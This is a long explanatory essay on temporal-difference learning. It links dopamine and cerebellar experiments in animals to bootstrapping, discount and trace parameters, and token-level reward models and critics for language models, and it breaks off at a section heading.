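The training target may also depend on inference. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum played 14 rats sound A followed by sound B, and sound C followed by sound D, with no reward. Over the next six days, B was followed by flavoured milk and D by nothing. When the rats later heard A, their dopamine neurons responded to it as a sign of reward, although A had never come before milk and B had not yet predicted milk when it followed A.

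Plain TD learning can't produce that response, but Byrnes's circuit can if A brings B to mind. The predictor's output then depends on a thought from the rat's model of the world, and that output can still serve as the target for whatever came before A. Such a brain could use both bootstrapping and inference, so it is hard to tell from behaviour alone how much each contributes.

### A signal that moves backward

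TD learning also predicts that, during training, the error starts at the label and moves backward through the earlier contexts. In the chain of three contexts, the error at the move from A to B is 0 on the first two passes, because B's output hasn't yet changed, and 2.5 on the third. With Monte Carlo targets, all three outputs rise together from the first pass, so a dopamine signal would shrink at the reward and grow at the cue without appearing in between.

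Amo, Matias and colleagues acknowledge in *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses* (2022) that for years nobody saw the signal in between. Their experiments found it in mice, both in the activity of dopamine neurons and in the release of dopamine in the lower part of the striatum. The details below come from their preprint, *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning* (2020).

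Untrained mice smelled an odour and, after a delay longer than in the group's earlier work, received water. A fluorescent sensor tracked dopamine. Early in training, dopamine activity before the water peaked late in the delay, and by the end it peaked just after the odour. The experimenters located the peak in every trial and found that it moved about 4 milliseconds earlier per trial while learning lasted, or about one second per 250 trials. The shift appeared in every mouse in this experiment.

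The dopamine peak also moved backward in well-trained mice, and faster, when an odour that had predicted nothing, or an unpleasant puff of air, began to predict water. Responses to a new odour were harder to interpret because the odour itself triggered an initial burst, but a second peak still moved backward through the delay. The timing of the mice's licking, which could have disturbed the recordings, did not shift consistently, and neither did a control fluorescence signal that doesn't respond to dopamine.

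The sensor responds slowly, which could have blurred the signal into a false shift, so Amo and colleagues simulated the effect of slow measurement. It made the small moving bump in a TD model easier to see but produced no shift in a model with Monte Carlo targets. The observed shift is the most direct evidence that some dopamine-based learning uses a later prediction as the target for an earlier one, instead of waiting for the outcome.

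It also counts against Byrnes's suspicion that step-by-step spread hardly ever happens in animals. But his argument about persistent contexts would allow a slow shift in this case, because a mouse waiting for water after an odour has gone may have little in mind that lasts from the odour to the water. Many TD models predict no visible shift when the context persists, so the lack of a shift in other experiments doesn't refute bootstrapping.

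### How a synapse bridges the delay

When an error signal arrives, it has to change the connections that were active a moment earlier, and by then different neurons may be firing. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, could solve this by keeping a short-lived trace of its recent activity. The update would then be

change in weight = learning rate × trace × error

A synapse changes only if it still has a trace of recent activity, as does one that carried the signal for "cracker in hand" half a second ago.

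Yagishita and colleagues measured such a trace in 2014 in slices of mouse brain. They activated individual synapses on neurons in the nucleus accumbens, the lower front part of the striatum, and released dopamine at various delays. The synapses grew, a sign of strengthening, only when dopamine arrived between about 0.3 and 2 seconds after the activity. That window is wide enough for Byrnes's illustrative time shift of 0.3 seconds, but a ten-minute bus ride to lunch lasts 300 times its upper limit. A label that arrives with the food therefore comes too late for synapses that were active only at the start of the ride. Either later predictions serve as labels during the ride, or something else, such as a persistent thought, keeps the relevant neurons active until the food comes.

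The Harvard preprint *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing the whole loop. The researchers replaced the reward with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, adjusted to match the effect of a drop of water. Mice smelled an odour for one second, and on three out of four trials the stimulation followed half a second after the odour ended. No stimulation followed a different odour.

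Over days of training, the five stimulated mice developed a dopamine response to the first odour and a dip in dopamine when the stimulation didn't come. Three control mice developed neither. The new responses were only about 5 per cent of the response to an unexpected drop of water, perhaps because the stimulation affected only one small area on one side of the brain. Striatal neurons with D1 dopamine receptors responded more to the odour as training went on, but didn't respond to the dopamine itself. A predictor's output should behave this way. Neurons with D2 receptors showed no such growth in their response.

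The experimenters then stimulated the D1 neurons of mice without this training and recorded the dopamine neurons' responses. A steady train of pulses produced a burst of dopamine activity at the start and a dip at the end. Stimulation that grew slowly and then stopped produced a small rise and a large dip. The dopamine neurons responded mainly to changes in the D1 signal, as they should if they receive the difference between successive predictions. Because the mice had not learned anything about these patterns, Campbell and colleagues conclude that the subtraction is built into the wiring.

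The match with TD learning is closer than "responds to change". If V(t) is the prediction at time t, the error in continuous time is

rate of change of V + ln γ × V

When γ is below 1, ln γ is negative, so a constant prediction produces a small constant negative error. Dopamine did fall below baseline during steady stimulation, and fell further when the pulses came faster. A model with this extra term predicted new data better than a pure change detector, and models with more stages of differencing did no better.

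During deferral, the predictor in the salivation circuit also learns from the difference between a later and an earlier output. Byrnes places the subtraction inside the predictor, whereas the Harvard experiments suggest it happens between the striatal neurons and the dopamine neurons. This mismatch is only a small problem for his model, because he allows that dopamine could carry the error rather than the training signal itself.

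Campbell and colleagues estimate the discount factor γ at about 0.53 per second, close to an earlier estimate of 0.56 from mice in a different task, although another study's estimate was about 0.9. A reward thirty seconds away keeps about five billionths of its weight at 0.53 and about 4 per cent at 0.9. If human circuits discounted rewards similarly, predictions from this part of the striatum would do little to keep someone climbing the stairs for a sweater. Estimates for other parts of the striatum were nearer to 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Byrnes omits discounting from his account for simplicity but acknowledges that brains may use it.

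Recordings from monkeys also provide evidence that the brain predicts a sum of future labels rather than only the next one. The review *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a multi-step task in which rewards became more likely towards the end. The expected next reward therefore rose throughout the sequence, but the discounted sum of all future rewards was highest in the middle. The dopamine responses followed the errors calculated from the sum. This supports a textbook critic more strongly than the neglect of duration in people's memories supports the switch, at least when rewards come in quick succession and the animal has had long practice.

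The Harvard preprint doesn't test whether the dopamine response to the odour can teach the mouse about a still earlier cue. The Maes experiment addresses that step in rats, with natural rewards. Campbell and colleagues did connect their circuit to natural rewards by using a drug to silence the same striatal region in mice that had learned to expect water after an odour. The dopamine response to the odour shrank, and the response to the expected water grew as though the water were a surprise, while the response to unexpected water stayed the same.

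### Errors in the cerebellum

The cerebellum is the usual example of a predictor trained on labels alone. In the standard account, climbing fibres carry error signals to its large output neurons, the Purkinje cells, each of which receives a single climbing fibre. If a light regularly comes just before a puff of air to the eye, the climbing fibres signal the puff, and the animal learns to close its eye in time.

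In *Climbing fibers encode a temporal-difference prediction error during cerebellar learning in mice* (Ohmae and Medina, 2015), seven mice learned over 10 to 15 daily sessions to blink at a tone or a light that came 220 milliseconds before a puff of air. The experimenters then recorded from 51 Purkinje cells in trained mice. In 34 of them, the climbing fibre responded to an unexpected puff, and its activity dropped when the mouse blinked and no puff came. A predictor trained only on labels would have such errors too. The evidence for a temporal-difference error came from 31 of the 51 cells, in which the climbing fibre also fired at the tone or light. In untrained mice, climbing fibres mostly did not respond to these cues.

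The response to the cue appeared even on trials when the mouse failed to blink, so it wasn't a by-product of blinking. It also came at about the same time after the cue in a mouse trained with a gap of 370 milliseconds, so its timing didn't depend on when the puff would come. This fits a TD error, which is largest when the prediction changes.

Climbing fibres also fired at new tones and lights that predicted nothing, but stopped once the mouse had heard or seen them many times. Ohmae and Medina interpret this as a separate novelty signal. They could not follow one fibre long enough to see whether its response to the cue grew gradually, and they didn't test whether the response caused learning. Later work on mice has shown that artificially triggered climbing-fibre activity can replace the air puff, even when it causes no blink. The response to a cue could therefore plausibly cause learning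 too, but settling this would take the cerebellar equivalent of the Maes experiment, with a second cue before the first.

### Accounts that don't chain predictions

In 2007, Randall O'Reilly and colleagues proposed a different explanation of the dopamine data, a model called PVLV that has two learning systems instead of a single chain of predictions. The "primary value" system learns to expect a reward at the time it arrives and cancels the dopamine response to it. The "learned value" system links cues to rewards and produces the dopamine burst when a cue appears. It learns only when a reward is present or expected, so value does not pass back through the moments between cue and reward. A cue that has already ended can still gain value if working memory holds it until the reward.

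PVLV handles long delays much as Byrnes's proposal does, by relying on something that persists through the delay. But it has no deferral, because the system that learns about cues never trains on its own next output. O'Reilly and colleagues also cite evidence that first-order and second-order conditioning depend on different brain structures. They think this evidence fits several learning systems better than a single TD rule.

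Some of the dopamine data fit this model better than a simple chain. If a single prediction controlled both responses, dopamine should fall at the reward and rise at the cue over the same period. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* reports that in mice the response to the expected reward shrank within a single session, while the response to the odour took weeks to develop, long after the mice had begun licking in anticipation. Two systems with different learning rates would explain this difference in timing. But PVLV does not obviously explain a signal that moves gradually through the delay, as in the experiments by Amo and colleagues.

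Jeong and colleagues reject prediction errors altogether. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), they propose that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it. Suppose a mouse gets ten drops of sugar water in a session, and a tone came before eight of them, or 80 per cent. If the tone sounded 16 times, a drop followed it 0.8 × 10 ÷ 16, or half, of the time. The brain can thus work out how often a reward follows a tone from how often the tone comes before a reward, and it needs to do this learning only when something important has happened.

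In this account, dopamine signals that the brain should look for an event's causes. Once a cue is linked strongly enough to reward, the brain looks for the cue's causes as well. This produces second-order conditioning without a bootstrapped prediction, and silencing dopamine at the first cue should impair it. The Maes experiment therefore doesn't rule out the retrospective account. Jeong and colleagues ran eight tests and reported that the results in every animal challenged the TD model and agreed with their own.

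A later experiment on mice led to a different conclusion. When the mice received extra rewards without warning between trials, they licked less at the cue and their dopamine response to it fell. When a separate cue signaled the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. Neither the retrospective model nor the usual definition of contingency fit these results. That definition compares how likely a reward is with the cue and without it, and extra rewards raise the likelihood without the cue whether or not something signals them.

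A TD model can explain both results if it assigns a value to the wait between trials. Suppose the model outputs 8 at the cue. If surprise rewards raise its output during the wait from 0 to 3, the jump at the cue falls from 8 to 5. If another cue announces the extra rewards, most of their value goes to that cue and the wait gains little.

Critics can object that a TD model will fit almost anything if the modeller may choose how the animal divides up time. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2022) similarly argue in *Learning and expression of dopaminergic reward prediction error* that TD models of dopamine often depend on arbitrary and unrealistic parts, such as a ready-made chain of moments in time. The experiment with extra rewards partly answers this objection. Neural networks trained with a TD rule developed a representation of the wait much like the one the researchers had built by hand, so the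 model's success did not depend on their picking it. Dopamine may still reflect both kinds of calculation, or different ones in different regions. But together with the gradual shift and the wiring of the D1 neurons, the network result makes bootstrapping the better supported explanation for dopamine in the lower striatum.

### Byrnes's array of predictors

These experiments mostly concern a single prediction, of reward, but Byrnes thinks the brain has dozens to hundreds of predictors side by side, each with its own innate circuit and training signal. He identifies each predictor with a group of the striatum's main neurons, or of similar neurons in the lateral septum and parts of the amygdala. He calls all these regions together the extended striatum. In his account, each predictor's output goes to the hypothalamus or brainstem, either directly or through other structures, and its training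 signal comes back through one or more dopamine neurons.

In his view, most of this territory is devoted to a single prediction of how well things are going. The smaller "visceral" predictors, for responses such as freezing in fear, releasing stress hormones and activating the immune system, occupy parts of the amygdala, the lateral septum and the edge of the nucleus accumbens. A small group of amygdala neurons might always control goosebumps, but the animal's experience would determine what activates those neurons.

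An array of predictors can explain behaviour that is hard to explain with a single critic. In one experiment, rats learned that a lever appeared just before a squirt of intensely salty water, and they came to avoid the lever. When the experimenters then put the rats in a state of salt deprivation for the first time in their lives, the rats went straight to the lever, before tasting the water again. A critic that stored only "bad" would not have changed its prediction. Byrnes proposes that a separate predictor still signalled that salt was coming, and that the innate circuit, which now detected a shortage of salt, overrode the bad prediction. But rats would also do this if they remembered that the lever led to salt and inferred that they now wanted it, so the experiment supports inference about as well as it supports the array.

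The anatomical evidence for Byrnes's proposal is suggestive. He cites a 2023 study by Lischinsky and colleagues of two groups of amygdala neurons with different embryonic origins. The groups became active in different circumstances and connected to different targets, as two of the predictors in his proposal should. Other anatomists have described the outputs of the regions he assigns to visceral predictors as spreading in every direction. Hundreds of dedicated connections might look like this, but so might many other arrangements.

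A 2020 review by Verharen and colleagues identifies dopamine neurons that fire in bursts when something unpleasant happens. These neurons supply dopamine to five regions, four of which contain visceral predictors on Byrnes's map. A burst in response to a fright makes little sense as a reward prediction error, but it would make sense as a training signal that the freezing response should have been stronger. Fruit flies similarly have a set of small learning modules that each receive dopamine as a teaching signal.

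None of these studies traces a complete loop from one visceral predictor to its innate circuit and back through its own dopamine neurons, or shows the innate circuit returning a prediction when it has no label. Byrnes infers those steps from what such a system would need to do. He says he lacks conclusive evidence, and he has changed the map repeatedly since 2022, when by his own account he was confused about much of the anatomy. He also dropped most of a passage on the diversity of dopamine neurons after Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist, persuaded him that one of its findings had another explanation.

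Daw also co-developed the published model that Byrnes considers closest to his own, described in *A feature-specific prediction error model explains dopaminergic heterogeneity* (Lee et al., 2024). The paper starts from recordings of dopamine neurons in mice running through a virtual maze. Individual neurons responded to different things along the way, such as the mouse's position or what it saw, but they responded much more uniformly to the reward at the end. In the model, each neuron receives only some of the features used in the prediction. Its error combines the reward, which all the neurons share, with the change in its own part of the prediction. These errors add up to the ordinary TD error.

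Both proposals have many loops between the striatum and dopamine neurons, but Lee and colleagues divide up the inputs to one prediction, while Byrnes also has separate predictions of different things. Varied responses among dopamine neurons are therefore weak evidence for Byrnes's separate predictions, because a single critic could also produce them. A better test would use an event that triggers one bodily reaction and has little to do with reward, such as a chill that raises goosebumps. Byrnes's map implies that a particular small set of dopamine neurons should respond to an unexpected chill and come to respond to a cue that predicts it, whereas the model from Lee and colleagues gives no reason to expect either response.

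## Whether reward models and critics lie on a continuum

Byrnes's predictor learns from innate labels at some moments and from its own later outputs at others. He thinks the brain predicts several quantities this way, including valence, his word for how good or bad a thought seems, all things considered. He points out that the valence signal resembles a textbook reward during override, such as when someone stubs a toe, and a textbook value during deferral, such as when someone climbs the stairs to get a sweater.

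This observation suggests an argument that goes further than Byrnes does:

1. A reward model and a critic are both functions that training fits to numerical targets.
2. They differ in how much of the target is the learner's own later output. A reward model's target contains none of it, and a critic's contains a lot.
3. That share can take any value from none to all.
4. So the difference between a reward model and a critic is one of degree.

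The first premise is true except for models that learn from comparisons. The third is true because the switch in the salivation circuit can mix the label and the later output in any proportion. The argument depends mostly on the second, which Byrnes's observation supports less than it seems to. He compares the training signal with a reward and a value, but the predictor is the same function, with the same weights, on the stairs and when the toe hits the door.

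### Two ways to remove the learner's own estimate

On the street with two bakeries, the first sample is worth 3, the second is worth 5, and there are no samples after that. Each stretch of street counts as one step. Suppose a summing critic has a γ of 0.9 and, early in training, outputs 2 for the second stretch instead of the correct 5. Its one-step target at the top of the street is 3 + 0.9 × 2, or 4.8.

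An engineer can remove the critic's own estimate from this target by setting γ to 0, which leaves a target of 3. She can also keep γ at 0.9, wait until the walk is over, and replace the estimate of 2 with the actual 5, which gives a target of 7.5. Neither target contains anything the learner produced, but the first trains a predictor of the next sample and the second trains a predictor of the discounted total.

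The trace parameter λ controls how much the real outcome replaces the estimate. At λ = 0.5, the engineer averages the two, (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5, so the target is 3 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 6.15.

| γ | λ | Weight of the learner's own estimate | Target early in training | Output after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 3.9 | 5.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 6.15 | 7.5 |
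| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Two of these learners give their own estimate the same weight, 0.45, but one ends up predicting 5.25 and the other 7.5. The three learners with a γ of 0.9 give it weights of 0.9, 0.45 and 0, and all end up predicting 7.5. That weight therefore doesn't determine what a learner comes to predict. The second premise treats γ and λ as a single setting, but in these examples only γ changes the final prediction.

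### What γ changes

At a γ of 0, temporal-difference learning becomes ordinary supervised learning, because the later output drops out of the target. Pan, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *An MRP Formulation for Supervised Learning*, start from the supervised side and work towards TD. They take a set of labelled examples, such as houses with their sale prices, and move from one example to another as if each were a situation on a journey. Each label plays the part of a value. They then define the reward between one example and the next as

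reward = this label − γ × next label

The TD target adds γ times the model's prediction for the next example. Rearranging gives

target = this label + γ × (prediction for the next example − its label)

Suppose a house sold for £300,000. The next house in the sequence sold for £200,000, but the model predicts £220,000 for it. The target for the first house is £310,000 if γ is 0.5, and £300,000, the same as its label, if γ is 0.

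The TD version adds a neighbour's error to each label. Pan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it estimates more accurately than ordinary least squares when the errors in the labels are correlated. With at least as many independent features as examples, the two methods generally reach the same solution. In a simulation with 100 examples, their solutions differed somewhat with 70 or 90 features and were practically identical with 110 or 130, except when the rule for moving between examples never reached one of the examples.

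The house-price model bootstraps, but it doesn't predict anything about the future, because the next house is only another row in the file. Changing γ doesn't change what it predicts either, because Pan and colleagues redefine the reward each time to keep each house's value equal to its price. In the street example, the bakeries fix the rewards, so a larger γ makes the prediction cover more of the future. If γ is the probability of continuing at each step, the prediction covers an average of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is one step when γ is 0, ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99.

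The salivation circuit's switch changes γ, since the continuation weight is 1 − g, where g is the label's weight. If g were always 0.3, the output would settle at an average of future labels with weights of 0.3, 0.21, 0.147 and so on. At 0.3 seconds per step, that average extends about one second ahead. With g at 0.001, it extends about five minutes ahead. Byrnes's circuit therefore contains a continuum, from predicting the next instant's label to predicting labels over a long period. The mixture of label and later output sets the position on it by changing the horizon. In other learners, an engineer can change the amount of bootstrapping without changing the horizon.

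### What λ changes

The bakery example has only two steps. For longer sequences, the λ-target combines several targets that each wait a different number of steps before they use the learner's estimate. The n-step target is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ × P(the context n steps later)

If N steps remain until the end, the λ-target, as van Seijen, Mahmood and colleagues (2015), in *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning*, define it, is

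(1 − λ) × [1-step target + λ × 2-step target + … + λᴺ⁻² × (N − 1)-step target] + λᴺ⁻¹ × return

The weights add up to 1. With λ at 0, only the one-step target remains, and with λ at 1, only the return.

After two passes through the chain of three contexts, the outputs for B and C were 2.5 and 7.5, and a label of 10 followed C. The one-step target for A is therefore 2.5, the two-step target is 7.5, and the return is 10. With λ at 0.5, these targets have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the λ-target is 5.625.

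Once every output in the chain is 10, all three targets are 10, and so is any mixture of them. More generally, the same is true when each context has its own number and includes everything relevant. If all the outputs are correct, the value of the present context equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next context, by definition. The one-step target and all the longer ones are then right on average, so any λ leaves the correct outputs unchanged. There is no other resting point, by the same shrinking-gap argument that showed the salivation predictor has only one.

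In this exact case, λ affects only how the learner reaches the answer. A higher λ makes the target noisier but less dependent on estimates that may still be wrong, and van Seijen and colleagues note that the best compromise varies by task. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) likewise presents Monte Carlo and TD learning as methods for the same prediction problem, differing in how long the learner has to wait for a target.

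Even that distinction can blur, because a Monte Carlo learner that updates during an episode also bootstraps for a while. Van Seijen and colleagues describe a learner that gives each situation a series of provisional targets, the first using one step of data, the next two, and so on. With λ at 1, the Monte Carlo case, every provisional target includes the learner's own estimate of what comes after the latest observation. This estimate drops out only when the episode ends.

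### Eight episodes

With little data, λ can change the answer considerably. Sutton and Barto's textbook has an example with two states, A and B, no discounting, and eight episodes. One episode starts in A, moves to B with a reward of 0, and ends with a reward of 0. The other seven start in B, and six end with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.

Both methods give B a value of 0.75, because six of the eight visits to it ended with a reward of 1. A Monte Carlo learner averages the returns that followed A, and the only one was 0, so it gives A a value of 0. A TD learner that repeats the episodes until its outputs settle gives A a value of 0.75, because A led to B. Intermediate values of λ give A a value of 0.75 × (1 − λ), so a λ of 0.4 gives 0.45.

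As in Sutton's random walk, the Monte Carlo estimate fits the observed data better, but the TD estimate should do better on new episodes, as long as what happens after B doesn't depend on how the process got there. In that case, more data would remove the disagreement, because after a thousand visits to A the Monte Carlo estimate would also be close to B's true value.

If the condition fails, more data won't correct the TD value for A, just as it wouldn't for the unfamiliar position in Sutton's game example. A learner that treats "B after A" and "B at the start" as separate contexts avoids this error. But TD learning then also gives A the value 0 after the original eight episodes, because the episode that starts at A no longer shares a context with any other episode.

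*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) gives a commercial example. A company shows each visitor one of 100 versions of a web page. A few visitors click through to the checkout, and a few of those buy. The Monte Carlo estimate for a version is the fraction of its visitors who buy. The TD estimate is that version's own click rate multiplied by the purchase rate at the checkout, calculated using visitors from all 100 versions.

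Suppose that each page has 1,000 visitors, 2 per cent of them click, and 5 per cent of those buy. Each page then has about one sale. Its Monte Carlo estimate has a typical error of about 100 per cent, because the page could easily have had no sales or two. The TD estimate uses about 20 clicks from the page and about 100 sales from all the pages, and its typical error is about 24 per cent. But if one design tricks people into clicking, the visitors it sends to the checkout will buy less often than those from other pages. The TD estimate will rate that page too highly, and extra visitors won't correct the error.

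Cheikhi and Russo also simulated a layered process like Maystre and colleagues' example, with five states per layer. For the value of one starting state, TD learning's mean squared error was again smaller than Monte Carlo's, by a factor of about five, the width of a layer. Choosing between two actions requires estimating a difference in value, and for the difference between two starting states, the TD error was up to 100 times smaller. Paths from different starting states soon pass through the same later states, so the TD estimates share their later errors, and subtracting one estimate from the other cancels those errors. The Monte Carlo error for the difference grew with the length of the path, while the TD error didn't.

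### Too few features

λ can also change the answer permanently when the learner can't represent the correct values. Suppose a street has a single bakery in the middle, with a sample worth 4, and a pedestrian's predictor can't tell the stretch before the bakery from the stretch after it. The correct undiscounted values are 4 and 0, but the predictor has only one number, w, for both.

A Monte Carlo learner settles at w = 2, the average of the two returns. With λ = 0, the target is 4 + w before the bakery and 0 after it. Subtracting the prediction w from each target gives errors of 4 and −w, which cancel when w = 4. In general, w settles at 4/(1 + λ), so different values of λ give different answers however many times the walk is repeated. The root-mean-square error against the returns is 2 for the Monte Carlo answer and about 2.8 for the TD answer at λ = 0.

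Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a limit on this effect for the same discounted critics whose convergence they established. Let V be the correct values, V̂ the values the learner settles at, and V* the closest approximation to V that the features allow. Then

‖V̂ − V‖ ≤ [(1 − λγ) / (1 − γ)] × ‖V* − V‖

where the double bars stand for the root-mean-square size of an error, with each situation weighted by how often the policy visits it. In words, the final error is at most a certain multiple of the smallest error possible with those features. With γ at 0.9, the multiple is 1 for a λ of 1, 5.5 for a λ of 0.5, and 10 for a λ of 0. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0, it is 100.

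If the features can represent the correct values, the smallest possible error is 0 and every λ leads to the same answer. If γ is 0, the multiple is 1 for every λ, because the target includes no later estimate. The bound gives only a worst case, and a learner with λ at 0 may do much better.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy call TD learning "a continuum of algorithms", ordered by λ, but every algorithm on it estimates the same quantity. Their bound favours a λ of 1, though they note that experiments since Sutton's in 1988 have often shown faster learning with lower values. Cheikhi and Russo explain part of that gain for learners that keep a separate estimate for each state.

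### Critics that never bootstrap

A critic can be trained without bootstrapping. The parent at the baking contest could write down a guess at every stage, wait for the head judge's score, and correct each guess against that score rather than against the next guess. She would still be estimating how the contestant will do. Nikulkov lists the Monte Carlo and TD losses as the two standard ways to train a value function, and the result is equally a value function either way.

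This refutes the second premise. A learner can be a critic without bootstrapped targets, and the house-price model shows that training on them isn't enough to make a learner look ahead. Similarly, an apprentice judge who practised partly on his own earlier scores would still be judging finished cakes.

A defender could save the premise by defining critics as functions that bootstrap. Sutton and Barto's textbook does use "critic" more narrowly, for a value function whose estimates go into bootstrapped targets. But the continuum would then concern only training methods, because two functions could give identical outputs for every position of the car in the valley and only one of them would count as a critic.

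Separating γ from λ gives two continua. The discount factor γ sets the prediction horizon, which ranges from the immediate reward alone to the distant future that a critic takes into account. Each value of γ defines a different quantity to predict, and general value functions allow many more such quantities. For any fixed γ, λ sets the estimation method, which ranges from one-step TD targets to full returns.

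A reward model fits naturally on the continuum of horizons as the limiting case, where nothing is left to predict. When the cake is on the judge's table, the parent's guess and the apprentice's score should agree. An hour earlier, the parent had to allow for everything that could still go wrong in the oven. The difference between their tasks shrinks gradually over that hour, whatever targets either of them learned from. This supports the claim that the two differ by degree in how much of the future their outputs have to cover, which is a different claim from the argument's.

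### A verifier that scores unfinished answers

A learner's position on the horizon continuum can change as it reads a single text. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes a verifier, a model that learns to judge whether another model's solution to a maths problem is correct. One version predicts once, after reading the whole solution, while another predicts after every token, a short piece of text that language models read and write. The target at every token is whether the solution turned out to be correct.

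None of these targets contains the verifier's own output, so by the original argument the verifier would count as a reward model at every token. But after one line of a solution, it estimates whether the rest, not yet written, will be correct. If a language model completes an opening correctly six times in ten, the verifier's output for that opening settles at 0.6, even if every step in the opening is sound. The paper compares this version to "a token-level value function". At the last token, the same verifier scores a finished solution, as a reward model does.

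The version that predicted at every token had a harder, noisier task and learned more slowly at first. It eventually did better than the version that judged only complete solutions, which soon began to overfit, learning peculiarities of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. The paper suggests that predicting throughout a solution may encourage the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the final answer. If so, training it as a critic made it a better judge of finished work.

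### Scores without a zero point

Many reward models for language models learn from comparisons, and these don't fit the first premise. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose one, so nobody supplies a score for either. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns scores into a probability:

probability of preferring answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Scores of 2 and 1 imply that about 73 per cent of people prefer the first answer, and so do scores of 102 and 101, because the formula uses only the difference. Adding any number to all the scores for one prompt, and a different number to all the scores for another, would not change how well the model fits the comparisons. Training therefore provides a target for the difference between two scores for the same prompt, but not for their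 overall level.

Suppose the model scores two answers about a headache 2 and 1, and two cake recipes 7 and 4. The recipes' higher scores don't show that they answer their prompt better than the medical answers do theirs, because subtracting 10 from both recipe scores would fit the same choices equally well.

The critic's values for the car in the valley can't be shifted this way, because −40 means forty steps to the goal. Adding 10 to every value before the goal would leave most of the errors at zero, since each value and the next would rise together. But the value at the goal is fixed at 0 because no reward follows it, so the last step would produce an error of −10.

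This difference between a preference-trained reward model and a critic comes from what people record when they compare answers, not from γ or λ. In reinforcement learning, the closest counterpart to a score difference is an advantage, which Cheikhi and Russo define as the value of one state minus the value of another. A preference-trained reward model learns something like the advantage of one answer to a prompt over another answer to the same prompt.

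A critic can supply the missing zero point. Suppose it predicts, from the prompt alone, that the language model's answer about the headache will score 1.5 on average. Subtracting 1.5 from the scores of 2 and 1 gives 0.5 and −0.5, which measure how much better or worse each answer is than average. If all the scores for that prompt had been 100 higher, the critic would have predicted 101.5, and the differences would have been the same.

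## Reward models trained with bootstrapped targets

A reward model for text is usually a language model with an extra output that produces a score. It can produce a score after every token of an answer, but engineers normally train and use only the last one. The earlier scores are close to noise because training ignores them. In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained the earlier scores too, with the kind of targets used to train critics. Their experiments can test whether bootstrapping turns a reward model into a critic.

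### Scores for unfinished answers

Nikulkov, who works at Meta, keeps the usual training on pairs of complete answers and adds two terms. One, lookahead consistency, pulls the output at each token towards the output at the last token. The other, smoothness, pulls it towards the output at the next token. Write Rₖ for the output after token k:

lookahead term = sum of (Rₖ − final output)²

smoothness term = sum of (Rₖ − Rₖ₊₁)²

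Both sums run over the tokens before the last and treat the later output as fixed. If a three-token answer has outputs of 1, 3 and 4, the lookahead term gives the first two outputs a target of 4 each, while the smoothness term gives them targets of 3 and 4.

With a single reward at the end and no discounting, the lookahead term corresponds to Monte Carlo learning and the smoothness term to one-step TD learning. At every token before the last, the smoothness term plays the role that deferral plays in the salivation circuit. At the last token, people's choice between two answers replaces the label.

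The match with Monte Carlo learning is inexact because the target is the model's own final score, not a value from outside the learner. People who compare answers don't supply a number to use instead. Both added terms depend only on differences between outputs, so neither sets a zero point for the scores.

One of his examples is the question "What is the capital of Italy?" When an answer opens with "It is", the trained model's score first drops, then rises sharply at "Rome". The score falls again if the answer continues to "Rome, GA", a city in the US state of Georgia.

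### Judging from the first half

Nikulkov trained the models on a public dataset of about 80,000 answer pairs and held back a tenth for testing. He checked how often each model scored the preferred answer higher, once with complete answers and once with only the first half of each. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Base model | Complete answers, standard training | Complete answers, with both terms | First halves, standard training | First halves, with both terms |
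|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 84.2% | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 89.7% | 50.4% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 90.4% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 84.7% |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The abstract reports an improvement from 50 to 88.9 per cent, but the 88.9 is for the largest model, which already reached 60.1 with standard training. The gain is large for every model from 4B upwards and small for the 1.7B model. Accuracy on complete answers barely changes.

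A rival method derives token scores from the probabilities that two language models assign to each token. It did better on the first halves of answers for three of the Qwen3 models, including the 8B, where it scored 77.8 per cent. But it lost 6 to 11 points on complete answers, which reward models are mainly used to score.

The added terms raised the Qwen3 8B model's score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of complete answers, from 47.4 to 53.2, and the 32B model's from 73.4 to 74.4. The 14B model's score fell from 72.2 to 71.1. These results suggest that training a model to predict its own verdict early doesn't reliably improve the verdict.

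High accuracy on first halves also doesn't mean that the model is judging the quality of the first half. Suppose one careful writer wrote most of the preferred answers in a dataset and always opened with a short summary. A critic should give a high score as soon as the summary appears, even if the summary is dull, because good answers tend to follow it. Nikulkov likewise says that the outputs estimate how an answer will turn out, not how good its opening is.

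Such an estimate may not carry over to other writers. He tested this by applying a model trained on the 80,000 pairs to two other datasets. Accuracy on first halves was 84.6 per cent on the original data, 71.1 on the second dataset and 58.0 on the third. Accuracy on complete answers fell about as steeply, from 92.1 to 75.4 and 62.6, so the predictions seem to transfer about as poorly as the verdicts.

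### Each target on its own

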